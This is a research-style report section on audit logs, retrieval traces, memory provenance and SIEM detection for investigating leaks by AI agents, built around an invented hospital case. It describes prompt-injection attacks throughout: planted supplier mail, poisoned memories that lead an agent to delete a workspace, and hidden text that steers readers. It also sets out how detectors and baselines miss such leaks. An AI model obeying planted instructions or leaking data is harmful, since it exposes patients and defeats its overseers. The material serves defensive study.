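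A scan like this would probably have allowed the hospital's email, since the summary contains no name, number or suspicious command. A rule requiring approval for all mail to outside addresses would have held it until somebody read it. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend recording the approver's identity, the time, and the prompt the approver saw. The prompt matters because a clerk who saw only "Send reply to supplier?", and not the text of the email, did not approve a disclosure.

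An agent's audit log needs a separate entry for the result of each tool call, in addition to the decision to allow or block it. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a service that decides whether each tool call may run and saves its decision to a database before answering. In 70 runs with crashes, frozen processes, network failures and full disks, the service handled 155,946 requests. No decision that reached a client was missing from the log. But 287 requests had a recorded decision and no answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client had stopped waiting. An investigator who counted "allowed" entries as emails sent would be wrong about some of them.

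The hospital also has to choose what the assistant does when the log is unavailable. If the assistant must wait for a record, a database fault stops supplier mail, but letting it carry on gives attackers a reason to cause database faults. Shaw's system offers both options. By default, it lets the call run and marks it as having run without a decision. That is probably fine for reading a delivery schedule, but refusing seems better for sending mail outside the hospital, because nobody can recall the message.

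### What recording costs

The published overhead per event is small, but all the figures come from prototypes or controlled tests, so they indicate scale rather than the overhead a particular hospital would have.

| Mechanism | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Hash-chained record of an action (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | About 48 microseconds at the median, 512 bytes |
| Record of a transfer (Shah and Kathrotia) | 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds at the median, 524 bytes on average |
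| Mediation before a tool call (Nian and colleagues) | 8.3 milliseconds at the median |
| Saving a decision before answering (Shaw) | Limit of about 58 decisions a second per customer organisation, on one laptop |

In the same test, a structured record without a hash chain took 6 microseconds, so the protection accounts for about 42 of the 48 microseconds. About one event in a hundred took much longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because the system was sealing a batch of records.

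Shah and Kathrotia work out the storage for a large operator. A run with 1,000 events, at 512 bytes each, produces

1,000 × 512 bytes = 512,000 bytes, or about half a megabyte.

A million such runs a day produce

1,000,000 × 512,000 bytes = 512 gigabytes, or about half a terabyte.

Keeping 180 days of those records would take about 92 terabytes. A hospital whose assistants made 2,000 runs a day, with 50 events each, would need far less storage, about 51 megabytes a day or 19 gigabytes a year.

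Those sums exclude the text of messages and documents, for which the records contain only pointers and hashes. Screenshots are much larger. If an agent works by looking at a screen, archiving the images from one run of 1,000 transfers takes hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes.

The large operator could have trouble writing entries fast enough before it has trouble storing them. A billion events a day is about 11,600 a second. If even a tenth of these were tool calls that need a decision before they run, that would be about 20 times the rate Shaw measured for a single customer. Shaw's limit exists because each customer has one chain and the database adds entries to it one at a time, so an operator could get around it by splitting its agents among several chains. The hospital would log little more than one event a second, so one chain would be enough.

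### Detecting changed and missing entries

An attacker who controls an agent, or an employee with something to hide, may try to edit the log. A hash chain makes edits detectable by including the hash of each entry in the next one. If *e*ᵢ is an entry and *h*ᵢ its hash, then

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and ‖ means that the program joins the two pieces of data. Changing entry 7 changes its hash, which then no longer matches the value that went into entry 8. Nian and colleagues rank this above a log that merely forbids deletion, and rank digitally signed entries higher still, because an outsider can verify them without trusting the system that produced them.

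Bindschaedler and colleagues altered or deleted entries at ten positions in a chained log of 10,000 events. The chain alone revealed nine of the ten changes but missed the one to the last entry, because no entry followed it. Sealing entries in batches caught that change too. Neither method could detect a second, internally consistent version of the history. The researchers detected it only by comparing it with a value they had published outside the system.

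Missing entries are harder to detect than altered ones. Shaw set the database to confirm each entry before it was safely on disk, then crashed the database. In five runs, the log lost seven decisions that clients had already received, yet every chain still passed verification, because a chain without its newest entries is a shorter valid chain. Shaw found the losses only by comparing the log with the clients' own records. The hospital could similarly compare the assistant's log with the mail server's, since every email the assistant sent should appear in both.

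Bindschaedler and colleagues store the outside value on a public blockchain, at an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events. They recommend this for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party, and say that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits. The hospital could reasonably choose the simpler option and copy the latest hash to a separate system every few minutes.

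These protections don't cover events that never reached the log, and Bindschaedler and colleagues say explicitly that completeness is not one of their goals. A hash chain would have made Copilot's July 2025 log tamper-evident, but files would still have been missing from it.

### Standards are still in draft

An organisation that uses several vendors' agents needs their logs to use the same field names. OpenTelemetry, an open project for software monitoring, is writing conventions for generative AI. Additions so far include details of tool calls in version 1.38 and a record type for retrieval in version 1.40, according to the database company Greptime (2026). In June 2026 the project moved this work to a separate repository. Wang (2026), writing for the software company TrueFoundry, found that the work there still had "Development" status and no official release on 21 August, and advises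 developers to adopt the conventions but keep track of the version.

Shah and Kathrotia say that the conventions include times, component roles and tool-call IDs but omit trust and sensitivity labels, the effects of compaction, and how often an agent has used an approval. A hospital that adopted them today would get a common format for part of the record but would have to define the rest itself.

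NIST's work is at an earlier stage, a long way from a standard that a hospital could require in a contract. In its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks basic questions, such as what information an agent's identity should include and whether that identity should last beyond a single task. One aim is to trace an action to the agent that performed it and then to the person who delegated the permission, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Surapani and colleagues add that the paper calls for logs that agents cannot tamper with. The paper drew more than 600 responses, and Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* mentions a planned demonstration project.

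### When the log is itself a store of sensitive data

A complete log of the assistant's work would contain patients' complaints, staff conversations and the text of every email. Surapani and colleagues warn that this makes it a valuable target. The log can also create legal work. According to Office 365 IT Pros, the law firm Redgrave is concerned that if a log shows Copilot opened certain files, the other side in a lawsuit could demand them, even if Copilot consulted them only briefly.

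Nian and colleagues reply that poor design causes most of this and that organisations can record selectively, redact, encrypt, or store hashes instead of text. They concede that they have not shown which of these methods preserve enough evidence for an audit. The answer probably differs from field to field.

For identifiers, it is often enough to log a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key. An ordinary hash of a seven-digit patient number gives little protection, because a computer can hash all ten million possibilities in seconds and find the match. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes for fixed identifiers and a separate, restricted store for text that an investigator may need to read.

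Outgoing text belongs in that store. An investigator could use a hash of the hospital's email to confirm that a copy was genuine, but not to find out what the email disclosed. The mail system usually keeps a copy, so the log may need only a pointer to it, provided nobody can delete the copy while the log still depends on it.

Encryption can limit how much an investigator sees. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot read the rest. This works when the organisation cooperates, but a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could read every event in it. Destroying the batch key would make the text permanently unreadable, but the researchers do not claim that this would satisfy European rules on erasing personal data.

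The log's retention period is a compromise between privacy and the time leaks take to become known. Microsoft keeps audit records of non-Microsoft AI applications for 180 days under a pay-as-you-go plan. EchoLeak was published about five months after its discovery, and at that point a customer with 180 days of records could barely have looked back to the discovery date. Bargury warned about the audit log roughly a year before the fix. Agents with long-term memory need even longer retention, and Shah and Kathrotia advise keeping the source of a memory for as long as the memory exists.

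Unless the law requires longer retention, the hospital could keep the small records for several years and delete the stored text after a few months. If the hospital learned of a leak after that, it could still tell which patient's file the assistant had opened and where the email went, but perhaps not what the email said.

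## What must a retrieval trace show?

An investigator can learn from an audit log that the hospital's assistant opened the complaint file, but not necessarily which parts of the file reached the model or what other information the model had. A retrieval trace provides these details by recording what an agent searched for, what came back, and what the software placed in the agent's context.

An ordinary access log is too coarse to show which passages reached the model. One search may compare a query with thousands of passages and return the twenty closest, of which only five fit in the context. If the log has a single entry for the search, it may not mention the complaint file. If it lists every file behind the twenty passages, an investigator may conclude that the assistant used material that never reached the model.

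A length limit often determines which retrieved passages enter the model's context. In an experiment in *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026), software added whole passages in order of rank until the next one would have pushed the total past 2,048 tokens. Under such a rule, one long passage near the top can keep out several others. Only the software that assembles the context can record the final selection.

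### Retrieved, placed in context, cited, influential

When people talk about the "sources" of an answer, they may mean any of four relations between a passage and the output.

| Relation | Meaning | How an investigator can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | The search returned the passage | From the search program's record |
| Placed in context | The model received the passage as input | From the record of the software that assembled the context |
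| Cited | The answer names the passage as a source | From the answer, but only as the model's own claim |
| Causally influential | The output would have been different without the passage | By inference only |

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, similarly distinguishes between what software records as it runs, what an agent reports about itself, and what someone infers afterwards. It treats self-reports, including citations, as the weakest of the three. A model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on one it never mentions.

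*Beyond Training* (2026) defines retrieval logging as a record of what the search retrieved, what content the model received, and what the model cited. It finds that Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell tools that attach sources to retrieved or generated text. But the model produces these citations itself, and none of the four companies provides cryptographic proof of where the retrieved text came from.

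*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) shows how far the passages a model cites can differ from those that influence its output. The researchers gave a small model ten passages and asked whether two film-makers had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited exactly the two passages it should have. The researchers then removed one passage at a time and compared the new output with the original. By their measure, one of the cited passages had only weak influence, while seven uncited ones had strong influence.

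That is a single example, and the measure was crude. The average influence score was 0.97 out of 1, so removing almost any passage changed nearly all the wording, and even the "weak" passage must have scored about 0.65 or more. The example is a good reason not to treat a citation list as complete, but it does not show which passages mattered.

A passage can also influence an action that contains none of its words. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes a planted search result that makes an agent call a different tool from the one it would normally use. Similarly, the supplier's message may have caused the assistant to search for complaints and email a summary, although the summary came entirely from the hospital's file. Comparing the email with the supplier's message would not reveal this influence, so an investigator would have to test for it, for example by repeating the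 step without the message.

### The hospital's trace

Wang and colleagues recommend that a trace of retrieved memories record the query, the items and their original sources, how relevant each item seemed, whether it was still valid, and which later claims and tool calls it affected. In *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include a trust level and an integrity status for each item. The table applies these recommendations to the assistant's search for the complaint and adds the index version and the access rules in force. All the values are invented.

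| Field | Value | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Query, as the assistant wrote it | "infusion pump complaint" | The clerk never asked about complaints |
| Index version | Built 3 March, 02:00 | The same query may return other passages tomorrow |
| Passages searched, returned, placed | 38,000; 20; 5 | Only five reached the model |
| Identifiers and hashes | Complaint file 931, version 2, passages 1 to 5, with a hash of each | Identifies the exact text |
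| Ranks and scores | Ranks 1 to 5; a score for each of the 20 | Explains the selection |
| Origin and trust level | Hospital's complaints store, trusted | Separates internal from outside text |
| Access in force | Account 118 may read; no sensitivity label | Either may change later |
| Later tool calls | Event 7, mail to the supplier | Connects the file to the leak |

The trace should record the file's label at the time of the search. Suppose a manager marks the complaint Confidential the day after the leak. An investigator who looked up the current label would conclude that the rule for Confidential files had failed, when the rule did not yet apply to the complaint at the time of the leak.

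Ranks can help identify a planted document. An external message that ranks highly for unrelated queries, like the email in EchoLeak, is worth investigating.

The trace is most useful when an investigator reads it in order. This table lists the main events of the session in which the assistant emailed the supplier.

| Event | What happened | Text in context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The clerk asked for replies to the morning's supplier mail | Hospital text only |
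| 3 | The assistant opened supplier's message 2207 | Hospital text and an outside message |
| 5 | The assistant searched for "infusion pump complaint" | An outside message and an internal complaint |
| 7 | The assistant emailed the supplier | The same |

The word "complaint" does not appear in the clerk's request. The assistant first used it after reading the supplier's message. From event 5 onwards, the message and the complaint file were in the same context.

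This sequence makes the supplier's message the obvious place to look, but it does not prove an attack. The supplier might have innocently asked whether the pump was working well, and the assistant might have searched for complaints to be helpful. The investigator would need to read the message to find out. Legitimate work also often uses outside messages together with internal files. For example, a reply about a late delivery may require both the supplier's email and the hospital's delivery schedule.

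### Why a correct guess is not a finding

Agents often cite their inputs by short labels such as "in-3", which have meaning only within one run. To find out what "in-3" referred to, an investigator needs a table that links each label to a stored record. Someone exporting part of a log could easily leave that table out.

In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (October 2026), Yun, Kim and colleagues tested what happens when the table is missing. They used saved runs from AgentDojo Banking, a simulated bank in which agents pay bills and make transfers. Before each action, the agents had to write a short explanation and list the labels of the inputs they relied on. The researchers used a fixed rule to select 64 cases, each with one action and one value to trace, such as an account number.

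Two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then read the logs as an investigator's assistant might. They had to determine whether the value appeared in the user's request, which earlier records contained it, and which of those records the agent had cited. The last answer comes from combining two sets:

*J* = *H* ∩ {*m*(*b*) : *b* ∈ *B*}

Here *H* is the set of earlier records that contain the value, *B* is the set of labels the agent cited, and *m* is the table that converts a label into a record. The answer *J* is the set of records in *H* that the cited labels refer to. Without *m*, a reader can often work out *H* but usually not *J*.

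In one case, an agent read a bill, sent money to the account number on it, and cited "in-3". The log showed that the bill contained the number. Sonnet correctly answered that "in-3" was the bill. But without the table, the evidence did not establish this, so the justified answer was that the evidence was insufficient.

The missing table mattered in 28 of the 64 cases. In the other 36, either the agent had recorded no citation or the answer was an empty set regardless of what the labels meant.

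| Reader | Table supplied? | Supported answers | Justified refusals to answer | Unsupported claims | Unsupported claims that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | No | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Yes | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet | No | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Without the table, Sonnet found the earlier records containing the value in all 64 cases, and 22 of its 26 unsupported claims about citations were right. This performance would look good to anyone who checked only whether its answers were true. But an investigator with the same evidence could not have told which four claims were wrong. Before telling a patient that the assistant had relied on her file, the hospital would need a reason to believe that this particular claim was right.

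A correct guess can still help somebody decide which record to look for. It becomes a finding when they obtain the link and check it. Across all 64 cases, supplying the table raised the number of Sonnet's answers that matched the full record only from 46 to 49, but raised the number justified by the available evidence from 26 to 49.

Asking a second model would not have solved the problem, because in 11 cases both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer. Replacing the labels with random ones, which should discourage guessing, reduced Luna's unsupported claims from 21 to 14 but left Sonnet's at 26.

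A simple program that matched text and looked up labels gave the justified answer in every case, and declined to answer when the table was missing. Even with the table, each model gave 15 unjustified answers out of 64. The hospital should therefore keep the table with the trace and use a simple program to look up the labels, even if a model helps with the rest of the investigation.

The study covered 13 tasks in one simulated bank, and the researchers removed the tables themselves, so it does not show how often real systems lose tables. No human investigators took part. The study also examined only what the agent cited, which may differ from what influenced the agent.

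### Deleted and re-indexed documents

A trace may still exist after the documents it refers to are gone. If the hospital deletes file 931, the identifier in the trace no longer points to a file, and the text cannot be recovered from the hash. Yun and colleagues make the same point about their table, which gives a record's location but not its content.

Re-indexing can be more misleading than deletion because the identifier may still return a passage. Search software divides documents into passages, and an administrator may later change their length. "File 931, passage 4" could then refer to a different paragraph. The investigator could tell from the mismatched hash that the text had changed, but could not use the hash to recover the old paragraph.

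For sensitive files, the hospital could copy each passage that reached a model into the restricted store that holds its other logged text. Five passages from a search take up much less space than a snapshot of the whole index. If the hospital has to delete the passages too, the trace could keep the identifier, the date and the reason for deletion, so nobody mistakes a deleted record for one that never existed.

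The trace can also help make a deletion complete. Wang and colleagues suggest using these links to find the claims, actions and stored memories that came from an item that is private or no longer valid. Without the links, the hospital might delete a complaint but leave a summary of it in the assistant's memory.

### Memory carried between sessions

Many agents save notes for later use, and a model often rewrites the material before saving it, which can remove the evidence of where it came from. Suppose a supplier's message claims that the hospital normally sends suppliers a summary of every complaint. The assistant might save this as "Staff preference: send complaint summaries to suppliers." In a later session, the note would look like an instruction from the hospital.

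Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, found that this happened in 96% to 100% of malicious cases based on AgentDojo. The models were told to write helpful memories but weren't told to track sources, so the rate applies to a careless design. With one small model, only 8% of the attacks led to an unauthorised action, although 99% of the memories misrepresented their origin. A hospital could therefore store many such memories without having seen any harm from them.

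Checking the wording of a retrieved memory cannot recover source information that the system discarded when it wrote the memory, as *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) explains. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes an audit without that information as guessing which record caused the behaviour.

Xu and colleagues have the platform store the source, the trust level and the history of changes in separate fields that the model cannot edit. A phrase such as "confirmed by staff" in the note itself has no effect on those fields. Where a claim *q* rests on several observations *o*, it gets no more trust than the least trusted of them:

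trust(*q*) ≤ min {trust(*o*) : *o* supports *q*}

If a note combines a clerk's remark with a claim from a supplier's message, any statement that depends on the supplier's claim is untrusted. A recorded confirmation by the user can raise the trust level, but only for the action the user confirmed. Sensitivity labels should instead take the highest level among the sources, as in Copilot's rule that the most restrictive label applies.

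These fields are useful only if they are accurate. Xu and colleagues used them to decide whether an agent could take risky actions. When they removed 20% of the source information, the system let no attacks through but completed only 81% of the legitimate tasks, because it treated missing information as a reason for caution. When they forged 10% of the user confirmations, about 9% of attacks succeeded. The fields therefore need the same protection against tampering as the rest of the log.

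NeuroTaint, an auditing tool by Cai and colleagues, also saves source labels with a memory and restores them when an agent retrieves it. It uses those labels along with comparisons of meaning and tests of influence. On 400 scenarios, it found 93.5% of the flows from an untrusted source to a sensitive action, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES, an earlier tool whose labels did not last beyond a session. The researchers wrote the scenarios around the kinds of flow NeuroTaint was designed to find, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

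Li and colleagues tested a similar record on OpenClaw, an agent that can use files, email and long-term memory. In one staged attack, the agent saved a harmful command as a user preference, retrieved it in another session, and deleted the user's workspace. Their record traced the deletion back to the saved memory and then to the outside text that had started the attack. They staged only four attacks, which is enough to show that the approach can work but not how often. They warn that the record will have gaps if the software does not log how it assembles the context or when it reads and writes memory.

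### Summaries passed between agents

Source information can disappear within a single task if one agent reads the documents and sends another agent only a summary. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) studied this with 100 invented claims. For each claim, a model received several web pages that appeared to agree but all depended on one weak source, such as an anonymous guess.

Asked directly, GPT-4o recognised the problem in 97 of the 100 cases. When it then wrote a summary and answered the question from that summary alone, 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established, because the summaries had left out its judgement. When that judgement was attached to the summary as a separate label, the number fell to three.

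A label written as a fixed English sentence worked as well as one in a structured field, provided that the next model received it unchanged. But the next model will also repeat a wrong label. When the researchers deliberately used labels from an unreliable model, the answers presented the weak claim as established in 159 of the 164 cases where the label was wrong and in none of the 236 where it was correct.

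The handoff tests used four older OpenAI models and one claim at a time. They concerned a claim's reliability, not its confidentiality, but a sensitivity label could get lost in the same way. If one of the hospital's agents summarises the complaint for another, the software should copy the file's identifier, label and trust level from the retrieval trace and attach them to the summary, rather than rely on the first agent to mention them.

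### When only the leaked text survives

Sometimes an organisation has no trace, for example because an outsider used their own AI tool on a leaked document. Marking the document in advance may then help identify it. Ordinary marks depend on particular words or characters, which a model may change. *SemTrace*, published in August 2026, instead uses a choice of facts as the mark.

The method selects 24 true facts from a document and arranges them in 12 pairs. Each copy of the document has its own code, which picks one fact from each pair, and hidden text in the copy prompts any model that reads it to mention the chosen facts. Later, a separate model checks which facts a suspicious text implies and compares them with the code. If at least eight of the 12 pairs give a clear answer, the detector scores the text as the number of matches minus the number of mismatches.

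The researchers marked papers from two machine-learning conferences and had a model write peer reviews of them. They then measured how many reviews of marked papers the detector recognised before and after another rewrite. One version of the rewrite instructions warned that the text might contain an unknown mark.

| Papers | Before paraphrase | After ordinary paraphrase | After paraphrase with a warning |
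|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2023 | 100% | 68% | 98% |
| ICLR 2024 | 98% | 92% | 94% |

The warning did not make the rewriting more effective, but the rewriter did not know which facts to remove. The researchers do not claim that the mark would survive a rewriter who knew. They also set the detection threshold on the same reviews they used to measure accuracy, which tends to make the rates look better. A single model wrote all the reviews, following a fixed structure with a place for each fact. The researchers describe the results as preliminary.

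*SemTrace* would not have helped with the hospital's email, because a one-sentence summary cannot contain eight facts. It could also make a leak worse, since the hidden text contains instructions to mention details that the model might otherwise leave out. The method depends on the same weakness as indirect prompt injection, so it would not work on a model that ignored planted instructions.

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes a different kind of mark, which agents add to their own output through their choice of tokens. An auditor with the right keys can work out which agent wrote each part of a text, even if the logs are gone. The agents' operator must install the marking system beforehand, and heavier rewriting weakens the signal more.

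## Can security alerts and behavioural baselines tell a leak from normal work?

A security team can also look for unusual activity instead of inspecting the text itself. This works well against bulk theft, and planted decoys reveal some smaller leaks. A single short email from an assistant with valid permissions is much harder to detect. It resembles thousands of harmless emails, and leaks are so rare that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms.

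### How a SIEM rule connects events

A SIEM correlation rule links events that mean little on their own. It specifies the events, their number or order, the time window, and the field they must share. In an example from the security company Sekoia, a rule groups failed logins by user name and raises an alert when one user fails to log in to at least five different machines within five minutes. Elastic's *Event correlation (EQL) rules* recommends a threshold rule for counting events and a sequence rule when the order matters.

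A rule for bulk theft might read as follows, with invented thresholds:

> The system raises an alert when an account downloads more than 200 files within an hour and then uploads more than 50 megabytes to an outside address within the next two hours.

This rule would catch an employee who copies a project folder before joining a competitor. The table runs the hospital case through it.

| Step | What the SIEM receives | What the rule looks for |
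|---|---|---|
| The clerk logs in | A valid login from the usual computer | Nothing at this step |
| The assistant searches the files | A permitted search | Nothing, because a search is not a download |
| The assistant opens the complaint | One file | More than 200 files |
| The assistant emails the summary | One permitted email of a few kilobytes | More than 50 megabytes |

The rule raises no alert. With thresholds of one file and one email, it would flag the leak, but also nearly every session in which purchasing staff look something up and reply to a supplier.

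A more specific rule could flag a session in which the assistant reads an outside message, searches a store unrelated to the clerk's request, and then emails the sender. The SIEM can run that rule only if it receives all those events with a shared session number. Soto's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* shows how to search Copilot's audit log with the SIEM Splunk. The log omits the text of prompts, so Soto's searches cover devices, regions, applications and the origin of sessions. Those searches could help find a stolen account, but the hospital's leak came from the right person's account on the usual computer.

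### Two patterns of behaviour in one account

The hospital's assistant acts through the clerk's account. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that system logs often don't distinguish an agent's calls from the user's own actions. Monitoring software then builds a single baseline from the clerk's work and the assistant's, even though their patterns are very different.

Suppose the clerk opens about 40 files on a day of manual work, with a standard deviation of 10. On days when the clerk delegates, the assistant opens about 400, with a standard deviation of 50. If the clerk delegates on half of all days, the account averages 220 files a day, with a standard deviation of about 184. The table shows where an alert set at three standard deviations above the mean would fire.

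| Baseline | Mean | Standard deviation | Alert above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone | 40 | 10 | 70 files |
| Assistant alone | 400 | 50 | 550 files |
| Shared account | 220 | 184 | About 770 files |

With the shared baseline, the clerk could copy 700 files by hand without an alert. Timing also becomes less useful, because if the assistant runs scheduled jobs at night, no hour is unusual for the account.

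Credentials designed for delegation can carry separate identifiers for the person and the agent, so the log records both. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each agent a persistent identity linked to a named owner, rather than running it on the credentials of the person it serves.

A separate identity is still not enough if one assistant serves the whole hospital. The complaints team uses the assistant to read complaints every day, so a baseline for the assistant alone would treat reading them as normal, whoever asked. The hospital needs a baseline for each combination of agent and job role, which means recording who requested each task.

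Monitoring on laptops cannot reliably identify an AI agent that has no identity of its own. In *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a behavioural rule correctly flagged a coding agent because it started command shells while it had encrypted connections open. The rule also flagged a code editor and the Windows desktop shell, which do the same. It missed an agent that used a model running on the computer itself and another that worked through a browser. The test covered only 12 agents and nine harmless workloads, so it is better evidence of how such rules fail than of how often they do.

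### How to build and score a baseline

To build a baseline, a team chooses a unit, such as purchasing sessions that use the assistant, and a feature, such as the number of outside emails per session. It records the feature over a training period and stores the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. A simple score for a new value *x* is then

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

If purchasing sessions send an average of five outside emails, with a standard deviation of two, then a leaking session that sends six has *z* = 0.5, which is too low for any sensible threshold to flag.

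A baseline can also record which things normally occur together. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested 11 kinds of detection system on a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Some of the baselines flagged pairs that had not occurred before, such as a person and an unfamiliar service. Another model learned which events usually follow the previous two. For the hospital, an unfamiliar pair is the more promising clue. The first time the assistant opened a complaint during a purchasing session would stand out, unless it routinely searched every store and opened whatever came back.

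Detection also depends on how detailed the baselines are. In Canale's simulation, the system missed large thefts that appeared in only one log until it had a separate baseline for each account, database table and hour. It then found 29 of 39. Narrower baselines need more history, though, and a clerk who uses the assistant twice a week may not generate enough.

### Which features might reveal an agent's leak?

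The log fields described earlier can supply features that suit agents better than download volumes do. Each one also occurs in ordinary work.

| Feature | In the hospital case | Ordinary work with the same feature |
|---|---|---|
| Order of tool calls | Search, then send mail | Looking up a delivery date and replying |
| Outside text read before an internal search | Supplier's message, then complaint search | Almost any reply to a supplier's question |
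| New recipient | No, the supplier is a regular contact | The first email to a new supplier |
| Distance between request and action | A request to answer mail led to a complaint search | A vague request that needs several searches |
| Sensitivity of what the agent read | High, but the file has no label | The complaints team's daily work |

An agent usually has to retrieve data before it can send it, so a detector can look for tool calls in that order, but harmless work can follow the same order. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, tested such a detector. It caught about 98% of attacks in which a planted memory led an agent to email an outsider. Leong then ran 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models, in which agents could look up stored facts such as meeting times before emailing a team. The detector flagged 24.7% of these sessions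 when the lookup was optional and 57.6% when the instructions required it.

The detector flagged every harmless session in which the agent looked something up before sending mail, and no other harmless sessions. Leong concludes that this kind of attack requires a lookup before the mail is sent, but that this sequence is not a sign of malice. Leong therefore withdrew an earlier recommendation to use the detector as a first filter. The detector would also have flagged failed attacks on two models, which retrieved the planted instruction in every trial but sent mail only to the legitimate recipient.

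Checking for outside recipients did not separate leaks from normal work. The check looked perfect on Leong's original harmless sessions because they contained only internal mail. In a second test, it flagged all 129 legitimate emails to clients, vendors and auditors, because every one went outside the organisation. A check that required both an outside recipient and a prior lookup still flagged 58 of them (45%). A check for *new* recipients would flag fewer, but it would miss the hospital's leak because the supplier was already a contact.

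How far an agent's actions depart from the user's request is probably more informative. In *ADR*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to summarise a work ticket. The agent instead reads login keys and makes a web request. A rule cannot easily measure that difference, so their system uses a language model to compare the request with the agent's actions. The difference is smaller in the hospital case, since answering a supplier's question might reasonably involve a search about the supplier's product.

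Detectors also do much better with access to the contents of tool calls. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained classifiers on sessions from a research benchmark. The area under the ROC curve was 0.64, not far above chance, when the classifiers used only the tools' names, a hash of the inputs and the length of the responses. It reached 0.975 with embeddings of the inputs and responses. Even then, one of the classifiers caught just 37% of attacks that changed only a tool's input, such as a file path. A hospital that keeps message text out of its monitoring system for privacy reasons therefore loses much of the signal.

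### Why most alerts are false when leaks are rare

Suppose an organisation has one million agent sessions, of which ten are leaks. Its detector catches 95% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of normal sessions. The expected numbers of alerts are

true alarms: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

false alarms: 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alert in 1,050 is a leak. At five minutes per alert, an analyst would need more than 800 hours to find nine or ten leaks. The table shows how far the false positive rate has to fall.

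| False positive rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.5 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.5 | 8.7% |
| 0.001% (one in 100,000) | 10 | 9.5 | 49% |

The likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, expresses the same requirement in one number. Here it is 95% / 1% = 95. An alert multiplies the odds of a leak by this ratio. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026) calculates that if 1% of cases are malicious, the ratio must exceed 99 for an alert to be more likely right than wrong. With ten leaks in a million sessions, it must exceed 99,999.

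A hospital with 2,000 sessions a day would take 500 days to reach a million sessions. At a 1% false positive rate, it would have 20 false alarms a day, which a small team could review. But there would be only one real leak every seven or eight weeks, and the greater danger is that after a thousand false alarms the analyst dismisses the real one too.

A team can choose its threshold to keep false alarms near a target. One method, conformal calibration, scores a set of normal examples and sets the threshold so that only the permitted share of them exceed it. *ConformalGuard* (2026) tested this on phishing email with a target of 1% false alarms. A threshold chosen in the usual way wrongly flagged 1.94% of legitimate mail, while the calibrated one flagged 0.51% and caught 73% of the phishing. Calibration controls the false alarm rate but doesn't make the score any better at separating leaks from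 normal work. To calibrate for one false alarm in 100,000, the hospital would need about 100,000 normal sessions, or 50 days of its traffic.

### What combining signals can and cannot do

If two detectors' errors are independent, for both false alarms and misses, requiring both to fire reduces false alarms far more than it reduces the share of leaks caught. If each detector flags 1% of normal sessions and catches 95% of leaks, the two together would flag 0.01% of normal sessions and catch about 90% of leaks. Three such detectors would together flag one normal session in a million and catch about 86% of leaks.

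A harmless task often triggers several signals at once. A reply to a supplier involves outside text, an internal search and an outside recipient, so these three signals are far from independent. If the second detector fires on half of the first one's false alarms, the false-alarm rate falls only from 1% to 0.5%, leaving 5,000 false alarms per million sessions. Leong's 45% is an example of this overlap between two signals.

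A better approach weights each signal by how rare it is. Canale keeps a risk score *r* for each account or device and updates it whenever a signal with weight *w* arrives:

*r*(new) = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)

A signal's weight falls as its rule fires more often. In the version Canale recommends, a signal with a score of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.4 if its rule fires ten times a day, but 0.07 if it fires a hundred times a day. A signal of weight 0.5 and a later one of weight 0.4 combine to give 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, enough for an alert.

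Canale measured how many attacks each detection system found with at most ten false alarms a day. Passing some of the risk to connected accounts and devices, using the same signals, raised detection from 62% to 81% for attacks that spanned several systems. Fixed signatures found 73% of all attacks but produced 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 a day, they found 1%.

Canale describes these results as best cases because they are for company-wide attacks in an ideal simulation where every system keeps complete logs. When the simulated company grew tenfold, detection within the same limit halved. A complete system found 61% of attacks in its main test but 17% of attack types that nobody had used to tune it. On a real set of login records, Canale's systems found the planted attackers within the limit only once.

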